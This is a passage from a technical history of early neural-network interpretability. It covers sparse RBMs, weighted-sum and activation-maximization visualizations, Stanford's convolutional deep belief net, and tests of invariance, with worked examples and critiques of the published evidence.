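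Training alternated between a contrastive divergence step and a step that reduced the penalty by changing only the biases of the hidden units. In his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, Lee (2010) gives a simplified rule that worked about as well, which changes each bias in proportion to p − qⱼ. This lowers the bias of units that are on too often and raises it for units that are on too rarely. The contrastive divergence step still favors hidden units that vary from image to image, so they do not all settle at a constant 0.02.

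Lee and colleagues trained two such layers on 100,000 patches of 14 × 14 pixels from 2,000 natural photographs. The first-layer filters looked like short edges. Most second-layer weights were close to zero, and only a few were strongly positive or negative. For each of 200 second-layer units, they displayed a weighted sum of first-layer filters next to the few filters with the strongest connections to that unit. Some units combined edges that lay along the same line, as parts of a contour, while others combined edges that met at an angle, as in a corner or junction.

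Lee and colleagues also checked the pictures against the units' computed responses. The neuroscientists Ito and Komatsu had shown macaque monkeys pairs of lines that met at various angles and recorded how V2 neurons responded. Lee and colleagues gave the network the same kind of stimuli, moved each one across the patch to find the position where a unit responded most, and computed the responses through both layers, including the sigmoids. The units whose responses they show responded most strongly when the lines matched the edges in their most strongly connected filters, so the weighted sums had correctly indicated what excited these units in the full network.

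The test also gave different results for sparse and ordinary training. Lee and colleagues found that units responding most to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees made up 17% of the second layer in the sparse network and 2% in a network of ordinary RBMs, compared with 22% of the V2 neurons in Ito and Komatsu's data. The share in ordinary RBMs was low even when their first layer had learned edge filters.

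In a second test, the group added single bars, arcs, circles and "tri-stars" (three line segments that meet at a point). Many units responded mainly to one class of shape. More units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and far fewer preferred tri-stars. This agreed with another study of V2 neurons.

These tests were limited because Lee and colleagues left out units that responded most to random, slowly varying patterns, and because a unit can only show a preference for shapes it is shown. They took the results as a sign that contours, corners and junctions are basic to the statistics of natural images, and concluded that the results did not show that the cortex works like a sparse RBM. The angle test was still a real check on the weighted sums, because it compared the pictures with responses that the researchers had not used to make them.

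### What a weighted sum leaves out

If a second-layer unit has weight vₖ to first-layer unit k, and that unit has the filter wₖ, the picture is

weighted sum = Σₖ vₖwₖ

In matrix notation this is v′W, where v′ is the row of the unit's weights and W holds one filter in each row. The method needs no search or sampling, and it also works on autoencoders. In practice people keep only the filters with the largest weights. Lee and colleagues used three per unit in one of their displays, while Erhan and colleagues kept 100 and called that number the subjective optimum.

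The number of filters included in the sum can change the picture completely. For example, a unit's three largest weights might all be 1 and belong to filters that show the same bright line, while another 40 filters, each with a weight of −0.1, show that line too. The top three filters add up to a bright line of strength 3, but the full sum has strength 3 − 4 = −1, a dark line. Erhan and colleagues warn more generally that a picture made from very few filters ignores most of the layer below and may mislead. The danger is smaller in a sparse network like Stanford's, where most second-layer weights are close to zero, although many small weights can still add up.

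A weighted sum also ignores the sigmoids between the layers. Their effect appears in the gradient that activation maximization follows. In matrix notation, and with the biases left out, that gradient is

∂h/∂x = v′ diag(σ(Wx)(1 − σ(Wx))) W

The middle term holds the slopes of the first-layer sigmoids. If the slopes are all equal, they factor out, and the gradient points in the same direction as v′W. Erhan and colleagues state the condition as an absence of saturation, meaning that no first-layer unit is far along the flat part of its sigmoid. If two filters have equal weights, one whose unit has a total input of 4 contributes less than a tenth as much to the gradient as one whose unit has a total input of 0, but both contribute equally to the weighted sum.

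The condition is poorly met in the network where Stanford used the method. If a sigmoid unit has an average activation of 0.02, its average slope can be no higher than 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Most first-layer units in the sparse network are therefore on the flat, "off" part of the curve for most patches, while the few that are partly active have much steeper slopes and dominate the gradient. The angle test is the main support for Stanford's pictures, and the gradient argument adds little.

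Even when the slopes are equal at the start, the link covers only one step of the search. The toy network from the account of gradient ascent shows how far the end of the search can lie from the weighted sum:

h(x) = σ(4x₁) + σ(x₂), with ‖x‖ = 1

Both second-layer weights are 1, so the weighted sum is (4, 1), or (0.97, 0.24) after rescaling to norm 1. At that point h is about 1.54, compared with about 1.61 at the optimum, near (0.70, 0.71). The second pixel is only a quarter as strong as the first in the weighted sum, but the two are almost equal in the best image. As vectors, the two images are more than 30 degrees apart.

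The activations, however, are close. A blank image gives h = 1, so the weighted sum gains 0.54, almost nine tenths of the maximum possible gain of 0.61. An image can therefore excite a unit nearly as strongly as the optimal image and still give a different impression of what the unit detects.

In some cases the weighted sum shows nothing at all. Let u be an image of norm 1 that contains an edge, bright on the left and dark on the right, so that −u contains the same edge with the sides reversed. An invented unit that responds to both is

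h(x) = σ(10u·x − 8) + σ(−10u·x − 8)

h is about 0.88 for either edge and less than 0.001 for a blank image. The weighted sum is 10u − 10u = 0, a uniform gray. If the model generates both edges equally often, the average of the clamped samples is also gray, though the individual samples include both edges. Activation maximization returns one of the two edges, depending on the starting image. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond similarly to both kinds of edge, so the example is plausible for a network trained on photographs.

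### The three methods side by side

Erhan and colleagues applied all three methods to second-layer units of their deep belief nets, and showed the results for 36 units trained on digits and 144 trained on natural image patches. On digits, the three methods produced different pictures.

| Method | Picture of a second-layer unit |
|---|---|
| Clamped sampling, averaged | Almost always a whole digit, or two superimposed |
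| Weighted sum of 100 filters | Parts of the features found by activation maximization |
| Activation maximization | Sharper patterns, more like parts of digits than whole ones |

The report's abstract describes the results as "consistent across various techniques", but in the comparison section Erhan and colleagues write more cautiously that many of the pictures "share some features, but have a different nature". They also say they had no objective measure for comparing the three methods, so their preference for activation maximization is based on how the pictures looked.

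They also saw a use for both samples and optimal images. Activation maximization produces a feature, and the viewer has to work out which real images would contain it, while sampling produces examples whose common features the viewer has to find. Samples may be more helpful for learning whether a unit prefers sevens, and the optimal image for learning which stroke matters.

Erhan and colleagues kept only 100 filters for each weighted sum, which gave activation maximization one advantage in the comparison. They do not report how many units the first layer had, so it is unclear how much of the layer the sums left out. The weighted-sum pictures may have shown only parts of a feature because the method ignores the sigmoids, or because the missing filters held the rest. Summing over all the filters would have distinguished between these explanations with almost no extra work.

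Erhan and colleagues wanted, among other things, to check whether other methods would produce patterns like those in Stanford's pictures. Their comparison does not answer this, because they used ordinary deep belief nets without Stanford's sparsity penalty. The second layer of their network for natural patches showed gratings and Gabor-like patterns, while the corners they reported came from the autoencoder stack. This is the expected result given Stanford's angle test, in which only 2% of the units in a network of ordinary RBMs preferred angles near 90 degrees. The corners seem to depend on how the network learned rather than on the method used to draw the picture. A direct check would have required activation maximization on Stanford's sparse network.

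### What agreement between the methods can confirm

A gradient search can stop at a minor peak, sampling can stay among one kind of image, and a weighted sum can leave out filters that matter. Because these errors differ, a stroke that appears in the same place in all three pictures of a unit is unlikely to come from any of them. The features that the pictures shared for the 36 digit units therefore probably reflect the network's weights.

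Agreement between the two methods is much weaker evidence that the network has learned anything. In an untrained network with very small random weights and no biases, every total input stays close to 0 and every slope close to 0.25. The full weighted sum and the optimal image would then be almost identical, although the unit detects nothing useful. The methods agree best when a network behaves almost linearly, and its upper layers then add little to the first.

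Agreement between the methods also doesn't show which other images excite the unit. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* notes this limit for optimal images, and it applies equally to weighted sums and averages of samples. If a unit responds to a stroke in five positions, all three methods could show the stroke in the same position and miss the other four. The separate samples could reveal the variation if the sampling mixes well, but averaging removes it.

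An objective measure would have been hard to choose, because the obvious ones each favor one method. If the measure is how strongly a picture of fixed norm excites the unit, activation maximization wins whenever its search succeeds, while samples have the advantage if the measure is the picture's probability under the model. It would be fairer to test whether people who have seen the picture can predict the unit's responses to images that weren't used to make it. Stanford's angle test came close, since it recorded which new stimuli excited each unit, but the Montreal comparison included no such test.

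The side-by-side comparison also stopped at the second layer. A weighted sum for a third-layer unit combines second-layer pictures that are themselves weighted sums. It therefore ignores two sets of sigmoids, and errors in the lower pictures carry over into the higher ones. The Stanford group still used such sums to picture the third layer of its next network, a convolutional deep belief net, and reported finding whole objects there.

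## Stanford's convolutional deep belief net, 2009

Stanford's sparse network of 2007 had learned from patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which are too small to show most objects. At a machine learning conference in Montreal in 2009, Honglak Lee, Roger Grosse, Rajesh Ranganath and Andrew Ng presented a deep belief net that could learn from whole photographs of about 200 × 200 pixels. They wrote that its three layers learn "edge detectors, object parts, and objects". The object parts and objects were much more complex than the gratings, corners and pseudo-digits that the Montreal group reported in the same year.

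### One filter for every location

In an ordinary RBM, a unit that detects a vertical edge in the top left corner cannot detect the same edge in the bottom right, so the network has to learn each pattern separately for each location. In the convolutional RBM, the hidden units form groups, and all the units in a group share one small filter and one bias. Each unit applies the filter to its own window of the image, so the group's activations map where the filter's pattern occurs.

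The first layer had 24 groups of hidden units, each with a filter of 10 × 10 pixels. On a 200 × 200 image, each filter fits in 191 × 191 positions, which gives about 876,000 hidden units in all. Because the units in each group share a filter, the layer has only 2,400 weights, while an ordinary RBM with as many hidden units would need 35 billion. For a three-layer network on images of this size, Lee and colleagues found that computing the hidden activations took more than 100 times as long without shared weights.

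Desjardins and Bengio had independently built convolutional RBMs in 2008 and tried them on small image patches. The Stanford group mainly added a way to shrink the maps between layers while keeping the model probabilistic.

### Probabilistic max-pooling

Units in higher layers need input from larger regions of the image. Convolutional networks usually do this by max-pooling, which divides each map into small blocks and passes on only the largest activation in each block. The next layer then has fewer inputs, and a pattern can move slightly within its block without changing what the next layer receives. But max-pooling only works upward, so it doesn't provide the probabilities of the lower units given the upper ones, which a generative model needs.

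Lee and colleagues therefore split each hidden layer into a detection layer, which contains the units described above, and a pooling layer. Every block of C × C detection units connects to one pooling unit. At most one detection unit in the block may be on, and the pooling unit is on if, and only if, one of them is. If Iᵢ is the total input to detection unit i, and the sums run over all the units in its block, the probabilities are

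p(hᵢ = 1 | v) = e^(Iᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Iⱼ))

p(pooling unit off | v) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Iⱼ))

This is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The extra 1 in the denominator stands for the state in which the whole block is off. In *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, a revised version of the paper, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) explain that sampling takes little computation because at most one unit in a block can be active. This limit reduces the number of joint states from 16 to 5 for four detection units, and from 512 to 10 for nine.

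In an invented 2 × 2 block, the detection units have total inputs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these inputs add up to 11.48, so the denominator is 12.48.

| State of the block | Total input | Exponential | Probability | Probability for an ordinary sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left on | 2 | 7.39 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Top right on | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Bottom left on | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
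| Bottom right on | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| All off | – | 1.00 | 0.08 | – |

The pooling unit is on with probability 0.92. Ordinary max-pooling over sigmoid units would give 0.88, which is close. The results differ more when several inputs are similar. With four inputs of 0, max-pooling gives 0.50, while the probabilistic version gives 4/5, or 0.80, because it adds up weak evidence from several positions.

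The detection units in a block also compete, so at most one is on at a time, whereas four independent sigmoid units with these inputs would have an average of 2.4 on. The pooling unit stays at 0.92 if a shift in the image only rearranges the four inputs within the block, but the pooling units of both blocks change if the shift moves the strongest input into the next block. One stage of pooling with C = 2 therefore tolerates a shift of about one pixel, and only if the pattern stays inside the block.

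All the connections between layers work in both directions, unlike in the 2006 deep belief net. A pooling unit also receives a signal T from the layer above, and the program adds T to the total input of every detection unit in the block. If T is 2 in the example, every exponential grows by a factor of 7.39, and the pooling unit's probability rises from 0.92 to 0.99. The top left unit is still 2.7 times as likely to be on as the top right one. The upper layer can therefore raise the probability that the block contains a pattern, but it does not affect where in the block the pattern is.

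### The sparsity term

Each group in the first layer has nearly as many units as the image has pixels, so the 24 groups together have almost 24 times as many. A network with so many units can learn trivial solutions, such as units that each detect a single pixel. Lee and colleagues prevented this with a version of the sparsity penalty from their 2007 network. As they described it in 2011, the target applies to the average activation of a whole group over all positions in the image. The targets were 0.003 in the first layer and 0.005 in the second. At most one unit per block can be on, so a pooling unit over four detection units with an average activation of 0.003 is on 1.2% of the time.

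When Lee and colleagues removed the sparsity term, the first layer failed to learn oriented edges. They don't analyze the failure, but the reason may be that nothing else in the training favors edges over single pixels. With a sparsity target of 0.003, about 2,600 of the 876,000 units are on for a 200 × 200 image, or one for every 15 pixels. Detectors of single pixels would leave most of the image unexplained, so each active unit has to account for a larger piece of it, and edges are among the most common larger patterns in photographs. In his thesis, Lee concludes more generally that sparsity is "not only useful, but also necessary" when a network has over 20 times as many hidden units as inputs.

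Like the corner detectors of the 2007 network, the edge detectors in the first layer thus depended on a choice the designers made as well as on the photographs.

### Pictures from scenes and from single categories

Lee and colleagues first trained two layers on the Kyoto dataset of natural scene photographs. The 24 filters in the first layer looked like short edges at various angles. The second layer had 100 groups, and they drew each one as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, as they had done in 2007. Many second-layer features responded selectively to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces.

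Pooling makes a weighted sum less exact, because each pooling unit covers C × C positions and the weights from the layer above are the same for all of them. Drawing the picture therefore means placing the filter at one of these positions or spreading it over them all. The filter's position is uncertain by only a pixel or two after one stage of pooling, but the uncertainty grows with every further stage.

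For the object pictures, the group used Caltech-101, a common benchmark for recognition methods that contains photographs in 101 categories. They kept the first layer learned from natural scenes and trained two new layers on top of it, using up to 100 images from a single category. The second layer had 40 groups and the third had 24. Lee and colleagues show results for faces, cars, elephants and chairs. In each case, the second-layer pictures resembled parts of the object, and the third-layer pictures resembled larger assemblies of those parts. Elephants and chairs were harder because they vary more in shape and viewpoint. The group reports similar results for most of the other categories.

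The second layer learned contours and corners from natural scenes but parts of faces from photographs of faces. Whether a second-layer unit detects object parts depends on the training images and the size of the window it covers. In the object networks, a first-layer filter covered 10 × 10 pixels. Given the filter sizes and pooling, a second-layer unit covered 39 × 39 pixels and a third-layer unit 120 × 120. In their classification tests, Lee and colleagues scaled the Caltech images to 150 pixels on the longer side. If they used the same size here, a third-layer unit covered most of the picture.

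Lee and colleagues claim in the paper's introduction that the third layer learned "objects". When they describe the experiment, they say more cautiously that the layer combined parts into "more complex, higher-level features".

### How selective single features were

A unit whose weighted sum looks like a face may not respond to faces, so Lee and colleagues tested single features on images they had not used for training. They used three networks, one trained on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, and measured how well single features in each network distinguished its own category from the other two. Most recognition work at the time measured only how informative all the features were together.

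They used precision and recall. Suppose a feature has to pick out faces, and every image that scores above some threshold counts as a face. Precision is the share of those images that are faces, and recall is the share of all faces that the feature finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 if every face scores higher than every other image. If a feature ranks four images in the order face, car, face, motorbike, precision is 1 at the first face and 2/3 at the second, and the area is about 0.83. A feature that carries no information has an area of about 0.33 if the three categories are equally common.

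The averages rose from layer to layer for all three categories:

| Category | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 ± 0.17 | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Cars | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.23 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |

The first layer is not much better than chance, which makes sense because all three kinds of image contain edges. For faces, the third layer's average of 0.95 with a small spread means that nearly every feature was a good face detector by this measure, not just a few the researchers had picked out.

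Strictly speaking, these figures describe regions of units rather than single units. Lee and colleagues divided each group's map into a grid of regions and took a high quantile of the activations in each region, which is close to the strongest response there. They used category labels to choose the grid and quantile that would make the features most informative on average. This probably raised the scores somewhat, though it applied to every layer.

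Lee and colleagues trained the first layer on natural scenes and the two upper layers on the category being tested. The rise from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second for faces could therefore come from the added layer, the larger window or the change of training images. Testing faces on a second layer trained on cars, or on one with random weights, would have helped separate these causes, but they report neither test. The step from the second layer to the third is easier to interpret because both were trained on the same images, although the window still grew.

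The test was also fairly easy. A feature only had to separate faces from motorbikes and cars, so a detector of smooth, rounded surfaces might have done well without responding to faces in particular. The backgrounds could also have helped, since *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) points out that the background in Caltech-101 varies strongly with the category.

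### Recognition scores

Lee and colleagues also used the networks for ordinary classification. They took the two-layer network that had learned from natural scenes, computed its activations for Caltech-101 images at two scales, and trained a support vector machine to classify the images from those activations. With 30 labeled images per category, accuracy was 60.5% using the first layer alone and 65.4% using both layers. With 15 images, the figures were 53.2% and 57.7%. The best comparable method that used a single type of hand-designed feature reached 66.2% with 30 images. The network had never trained on the Caltech images, and Lee and colleagues concluded that its features were highly general.

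However, high accuracy on Caltech-101 did not require learned features. Pinto and colleagues had already built a deliberately simple model of area V1 with fixed Gabor filters. They expected it to do poorly, but it reached 67% with 30 training images per category and 61% with 15, slightly better than the convolutional deep belief net. On a task with only two categories, cars and planes, the same model's accuracy fell to the chance level of 50% once they varied the position, size and pose of the objects enough. They concluded that Caltech-101 was an inadequate test.

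Networks with random filters also came close. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and Ranzato report almost 63% on Caltech-101 for a two-stage convolutional network with random filters, provided that it had suitable nonlinearities and pooling. Saxe, Koh, Ng and colleagues (2011) recommended in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* that the accuracy of random weights be reported alongside that of trained ones, to show what the architecture contributes. The classifiers and other details differ between these systems, so a gap of two or three points is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 65.4% shows that the features were useful for recognition, but not that any of them represented an object.

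On MNIST, a separate network with two layers of 40 groups each had a test error of 0.82% with a classifier trained on all 60,000 labeled digits. The best competing method in the same table had an error of 0.64%. With only 1,000 labeled digits, the network had the lowest error in the table, at 2.62%. Its first layer learned pen strokes and its second layer learned larger parts of digits, which roughly matches what the Montreal group saw with activation maximization in a network without convolution.

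### Filling in half a face

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the network could use its upper layers to infer missing parts of an image. They took face images not used in training and set the left half of each to zero. They then ran 20 rounds of Gibbs sampling over all the hidden layers and visualized the second layer's activations as an image. As a control, they ran a single upward pass through the network.

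In the control, the second layer hardly responded on the blank side, since the layer below supplied no evidence there. With full sampling, parts of a face appeared on that side. In a blank region, the detection units receive little input beyond their biases, which the sparsity term has made negative. Suppose that each of four units in a block has a total input of −4. The pooling formula then gives the pooling unit a 0.07 probability of being on. If the third layer detects a face from the visible half and sends down a signal of 4, all four inputs rise to 0 and the probability becomes 0.80.

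The control makes this a good experiment because only information from above was added. The result supports the claim that the third layer had learned how the parts of a face are arranged, which neither a weighted sum nor a test of selectivity can establish. However, Lee and colleagues show only selected examples and do not report how accurate the restored halves were. If every face in the photographs has about the same size and position, a network could produce a plausible result by filling in an average face. Comparing the restored half with the hidden half of the same face, and with the halves of other faces, would have shown whether the result depended on the person. In 2011, Lee and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and doubted that it could compete with specialized methods for completing faces.

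### The objection to curated images

The most serious objection came from the Google–Stanford group, which included Ng. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* says that the earlier network could learn a face detector, but that its training had required "a certain degree of supervision during dataset construction" because the Caltech images are "aligned, homogeneous and belong to one selected category".

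Using only training images that contain faces supplies some of the information that labels would. Faces are then the main regularity in the data, so an unsupervised method that finds the main regularity will find faces. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, explaining that the images were unlabeled "in that the position of the object is unspecified".

But in Caltech-101 the position varied little. Ponce, Berg and colleagues, in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, describe its objects as roughly centered, similar in size and orientation within each category, and mostly free of surrounding clutter. They show pictures made by averaging all the images in a category, pixel by pixel. If the objects had varied widely in position and pose, the averages would have been almost uniform blurs, but people could still recognize many of the categories. Averaging could therefore produce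 a picture of an object without any learning.

This weakens the evidence for object detectors in the third layer more than the evidence for part detectors in the second. A third-layer unit with a window of 120 × 120 pixels could look like a face detector by matching something close to the average face. Alignment helps a second-layer filter less, because the filter covers a much smaller window and applies everywhere in the image, so it has to match a local pattern worth detecting wherever it occurs.

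Lee's thesis has further evidence on alignment. He trained second-layer features on MSRC-21, 591 photographs in which objects vary much more in scale, position, shape and appearance than in Caltech-101. The network received no information about where the objects were. The pictures of the features learned for books, bicycles, airplanes and chairs again appeared to show meaningful parts. Adding the features to a program that assigns a category to every pixel of an image raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 78.0%. Parts can therefore emerge without close alignment, but Lee still trained on one category at a time and did not add a third layer.

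The 2009 paper had already partly addressed the complaint about single categories. Lee and colleagues trained the second and third layers of another network on a mixture of cars, faces, motorbikes and airplanes, without category labels. Some second-layer features were parts specific to one category, and others were parts shared by several. The third-layer features were more specific to particular objects. The Google–Stanford group did not mention this network in their criticism.

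The precision-recall test did not suit the mixture, because nobody could know in advance which category a feature was supposed to detect. The researchers measured conditional entropy instead. For each feature, they looked at the cases in which its value exceeded 0.95 and asked how uncertain the category still was:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of category c among those cases. If four equally common categories remain equally likely, H is 2 bits. If half the cases are faces and half are cars, it is 1 bit. With 90% faces and 10% cars it is 0.47, and with faces alone it is 0. The values were progressively lower in higher layers, so strong responses said more about the category there. Lee and colleagues published them as a histogram, without averages.

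Conditional entropy is a weaker test than the area under the precision-recall curve because it does not count the images that a feature misses. A feature that exceeds 0.95 for only three images, all of them faces, gets a perfect score of 0 even if it misses all other faces. The test can show that strong responses are specific to a category, but not that the feature detects the category reliably.

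The mixture answers part of the objection, since its images did not all come from one selected category. No label or separate training run distinguished faces from cars, yet the network's third-layer features tended to separate them through unsupervised learning.

The other parts of the objection remain. The images still came from Caltech-101, with centered objects in standard poses, and people had chosen which four categories to include. The same four categories make up Caltech 4, an older collection. According to Ponce and colleagues, several methods were already close to 100% accurate at telling its objects from background. The four categories differ so clearly in shape and setting that their images form natural clusters, and a network can separate them without having learned much about what defines a face. A mixture of many categories, with objects at random positions and sizes, would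 have been a much harder test.

The network trained on natural scenes comes closest to learning without such selection. It had only two layers, which learned edges, contours and corners, and Lee and colleagues report no object parts from it. Their evidence for "object parts, and objects" therefore comes entirely from images that people had sorted by category. That evidence is good for parts but weaker for objects, because the third-layer units had such large windows and the objects were so well aligned.

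## What one best image leaves out: tests of invariance, 2009–2010

The Stanford group's evidence for object units came from photographs with centered objects in standard poses, so it could not show whether a unit would still respond to a face that had moved or tilted. Activation maximization cannot show this either, because it returns only the image that excites a unit most, and two units with the same optimal image can respond very differently to altered versions of that image.

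### Two units with the same optimal image

Let w be a small picture of parallel stripes and w′ the same stripes shifted sideways by a quarter of a cycle. Both have norm 1, and w·w′ = 0. The mixture (cos α)w + (sin α)w′ is then the same pattern shifted by α, where 360° is a full cycle. Take two invented units:

A(x) = w·x

B(x) = 0.1(w·x) + 0.9√((w·x)² + (w′·x)²)

| Shift of the stripes | Unit A | Unit B |
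|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 180° (light and dark swapped) | −1.00 | 0.80 |

Among images of norm 1, both units reach their maximum of 1 only at w, so activation maximization returns the same image for both. Unit A, a template matcher, drops to zero after a quarter-cycle shift, whereas unit B behaves much like a complex cell and its response hardly changes.

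More random starts would not help reveal invariance, because each unit has only one peak. Even when most of the Montreal group's nine starts led to the same pattern, the unit could have tolerated shifts in the pattern's position. This could happen if the unit slightly preferred one position and the search ran long enough to follow the weak gradient to it. Cadena and colleagues concluded in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) that the set of images that strongly excite a unit reveals more about its function than the single best image.

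### Scoring a unit by how often it fires

A Stanford group that included Lee and Ng proposed a direct test. Goodfellow, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, scored each unit as follows:

1. Show the unit random images and set a threshold that its activation exceeds for 1% of them. Above the threshold, the unit counts as firing. The share of random images for which it fires is its global firing rate, G.
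2. Find the images that excite the unit most, or nearly so.
3. Alter each of these images by limited amounts, for example by rotating it up to 15 degrees.
4. Measure the share of altered images for which the unit still fires. This is its local firing rate, L.
5. Divide: S = L / G.

The threshold is necessary because a unit that is always on is perfectly invariant but detects nothing. With G at 1%, a unit that fires for 40% of the altered images scores 40. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and 100 is the maximum. The autoencoders in this study had units with outputs between −1 and 1, which may signal a feature with a low value as easily as a high one. The program therefore counted whichever sign gave the better score, unless training had kept the unit's activations sparse.

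Goodfellow and colleagues ran the test with two kinds of image. One was a synthetic grating, whose brightness rises and falls across the image as a sine wave. They found the grating that excited a unit most, then changed its phase to shift the stripes or its orientation to rotate them. For more complicated changes, they filmed outdoor scenes at 60 frames per second. As the altered images, they used patches from the same location up to five frames (a twelfth of a second) earlier or later. Film can show an object turning in depth, which is hard to simulate from a photograph.

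The films of sideways movement gave scores similar to those from shifted gratings across 378 one-layer autoencoders. The agreement was weaker for rotation, perhaps because the researchers had turned the camera by hand, which introduced other movements.

### Small gains for autoencoders, larger ones for the convolutional net

The group trained stacked autoencoders with one to three layers on 14 × 14 pixel patches. They tried 73 networks, picked the best settings at each depth and retrained those networks 100 times from new random weights. A network's score was the average over the top 20% of units in its deepest layer.

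The average score rose with depth by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), but the rise was small. The plotted averages all lie between 16.5 and 21, so two extra layers added less than 4.5 points. With 100 copies at each depth, even a slight difference can be highly significant. The deeper networks lost a little tolerance for shifts and gained more for rotation. On objects rotating in three dimensions, average scores stayed below 11, so even the better units fired for only about a tenth of the nearby frames.

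Training settings seemed to matter more than depth. One-layer autoencoders scored 25.88 without penalties and 32.41 with the best combination of a sparsity penalty and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The highest-scoring networks had learned Gabor-like edge detectors. These figures average over all units instead of the top 20%, so the comparison with depth is rough, but Goodfellow and colleagues drew the same conclusion. In the paper, they described the autoencoders' gain with depth as modest. The abstract on the conference website omits that qualification, so its claim that the networks "become invariant to increasingly complex image transformations with depth" makes the effect sound larger than it was.

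The convolutional deep belief net, with its shared filters and max-pooling, gained much more from its second layer:

| Test | First layer | Second layer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 | 38% |
| Rotated gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 | 49% |
| Film, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 | 51% |
| Film, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 | 80% |

Goodfellow and colleagues emphasize that adding layers produced the largest percentage gain for rotation in depth, the most complex change they tested. In points, however, the score for rotation in depth rose by 8.6 and the score for shifted gratings by 26.6. A low starting score also leaves room for a larger percentage gain, since a score of 68.7 can rise by at most 46% before it reaches 100. After two layers, the units still fired for only about a fifth of the frames around their best images of turning objects.

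It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning. Pooling builds in tolerance for small shifts, and it should also help with small rotations, which move each part of a pattern only slightly. The window also grew from 11 × 11 pixels in the first layer to 31 × 31 in the second, and a small movement changes a smaller share of a large window's contents. In the autoencoders, every layer received the same 14 × 14 patch. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the different window sizes rule out a direct comparison between the two kinds of network. They did not report scores for a convolutional network with random filters and the same pooling, which would have shown what the learned filters added.

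They also tried to measure how much information each unit's response carried about the object categories in Caltech-101, and none of their networks did well. They suspected that the learning algorithms of the time could not produce units selective for such categories from natural images alone. This fits with Stanford's earlier network for natural scenes, which had no units for object parts.

### Moving away from the optimal image

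The invariance score covers only changes that researchers have thought to test. Another approach is to start from the optimal image and calculate which changes the unit tolerates best. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, developed it for units whose output is a quadratic function of the pixels:

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

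Here the matrix H contains weights for pairs of pixels, f contains weights for single pixels, and c is a constant.

Berkes and Wiskott explain why invariances can't be found by looking for changes to an image that leave the response exactly the same. The optimum normally has no such changes, because every step lowers the response, and almost any other image has far too many. With 256 pixels, the images that share a given image's norm and response form a 254-dimensional surface, and most directions along it mean nothing to a person.

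They therefore looked for the directions in which the response falls most slowly from its peak. To keep the norm r fixed, they moved the optimal image x* along a great circle of the sphere:

x(α) = (cos α)x* + (sin α)rw

where w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to x*. The slope at the peak is zero, so the second derivative determines how quickly the response begins to fall. Per unit of distance along the sphere, it is

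wᵀHw − (∇g(x*)·x*) / r²

The second term comes from the curvature of the sphere and is the same for every direction. Activation therefore falls most slowly in the directions with the largest wᵀHw, which an eigenvector calculation lists in order.

The same calculation distinguishes the two invented units, even though their optimal images are identical. For unit A, the second derivative is −1 in every direction. For unit B, it is −0.1 toward the shifted stripes w′ and −1 in all directions at right angles to both w and w′. The second derivatives at the peak therefore show unit B's tolerance for shifts.

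Berkes and Wiskott displayed each direction as a short animation that stopped when the response fell below 80% of its maximum or the image had moved 90 degrees along the circle. One unit's response was still 99.6% of its maximum at 90 degrees in the direction that shifted its stripes, but fell below 80% at 55 degrees in the direction that rotated them. Ruhr University Bochum's *analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* describes another unit whose first five directions look like changes in phase, orientation, position, curvature and size.

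Any unit has some direction in which its response falls most slowly, so Berkes and Wiskott needed a baseline. They calculated 50,000 second derivatives from random quadratic functions, which they adjusted to have the same mean and variance on the training images as the learned units. By this standard, the response was unusually flat in 28% of the directions across their 50 learned units, and 46 units had at least three such directions. The direction corresponding to shifted stripes was one of them in every unit. The training encouraged this result, because it used image patches that moved, turned and zoomed over time and rewarded outputs that changed slowly.

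### Learned and random filters at Stanford

In 2010 the Stanford group extended the method to units with any activation function by estimating the second derivatives numerically at the optimal image. They applied it to a tiled convolutional network, which Le, Ngiam and colleagues designed to learn invariance to changes other than shifts (*Tiled convolutional neural networks*). A second-layer unit in this network pools a block of neighboring first-layer units by taking the square root of their summed squares. The network repeats each filter only every k positions, rather than using the same filter at every position, so neighboring units can learn, for instance, the same edge at slightly different angles. Pooling these units gives some tolerance for rotation.

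*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* shows one unit from a network trained on small grayscale photographs. The unit's optimal image is a Gabor-like pattern, and the five changes to that image that reduce its activation least include shifts, rotations and rescaling. Its activation fell fastest when the pattern's two edges rotated in opposite directions, which suggests that the unit is sensitive to whether the edges are parallel.

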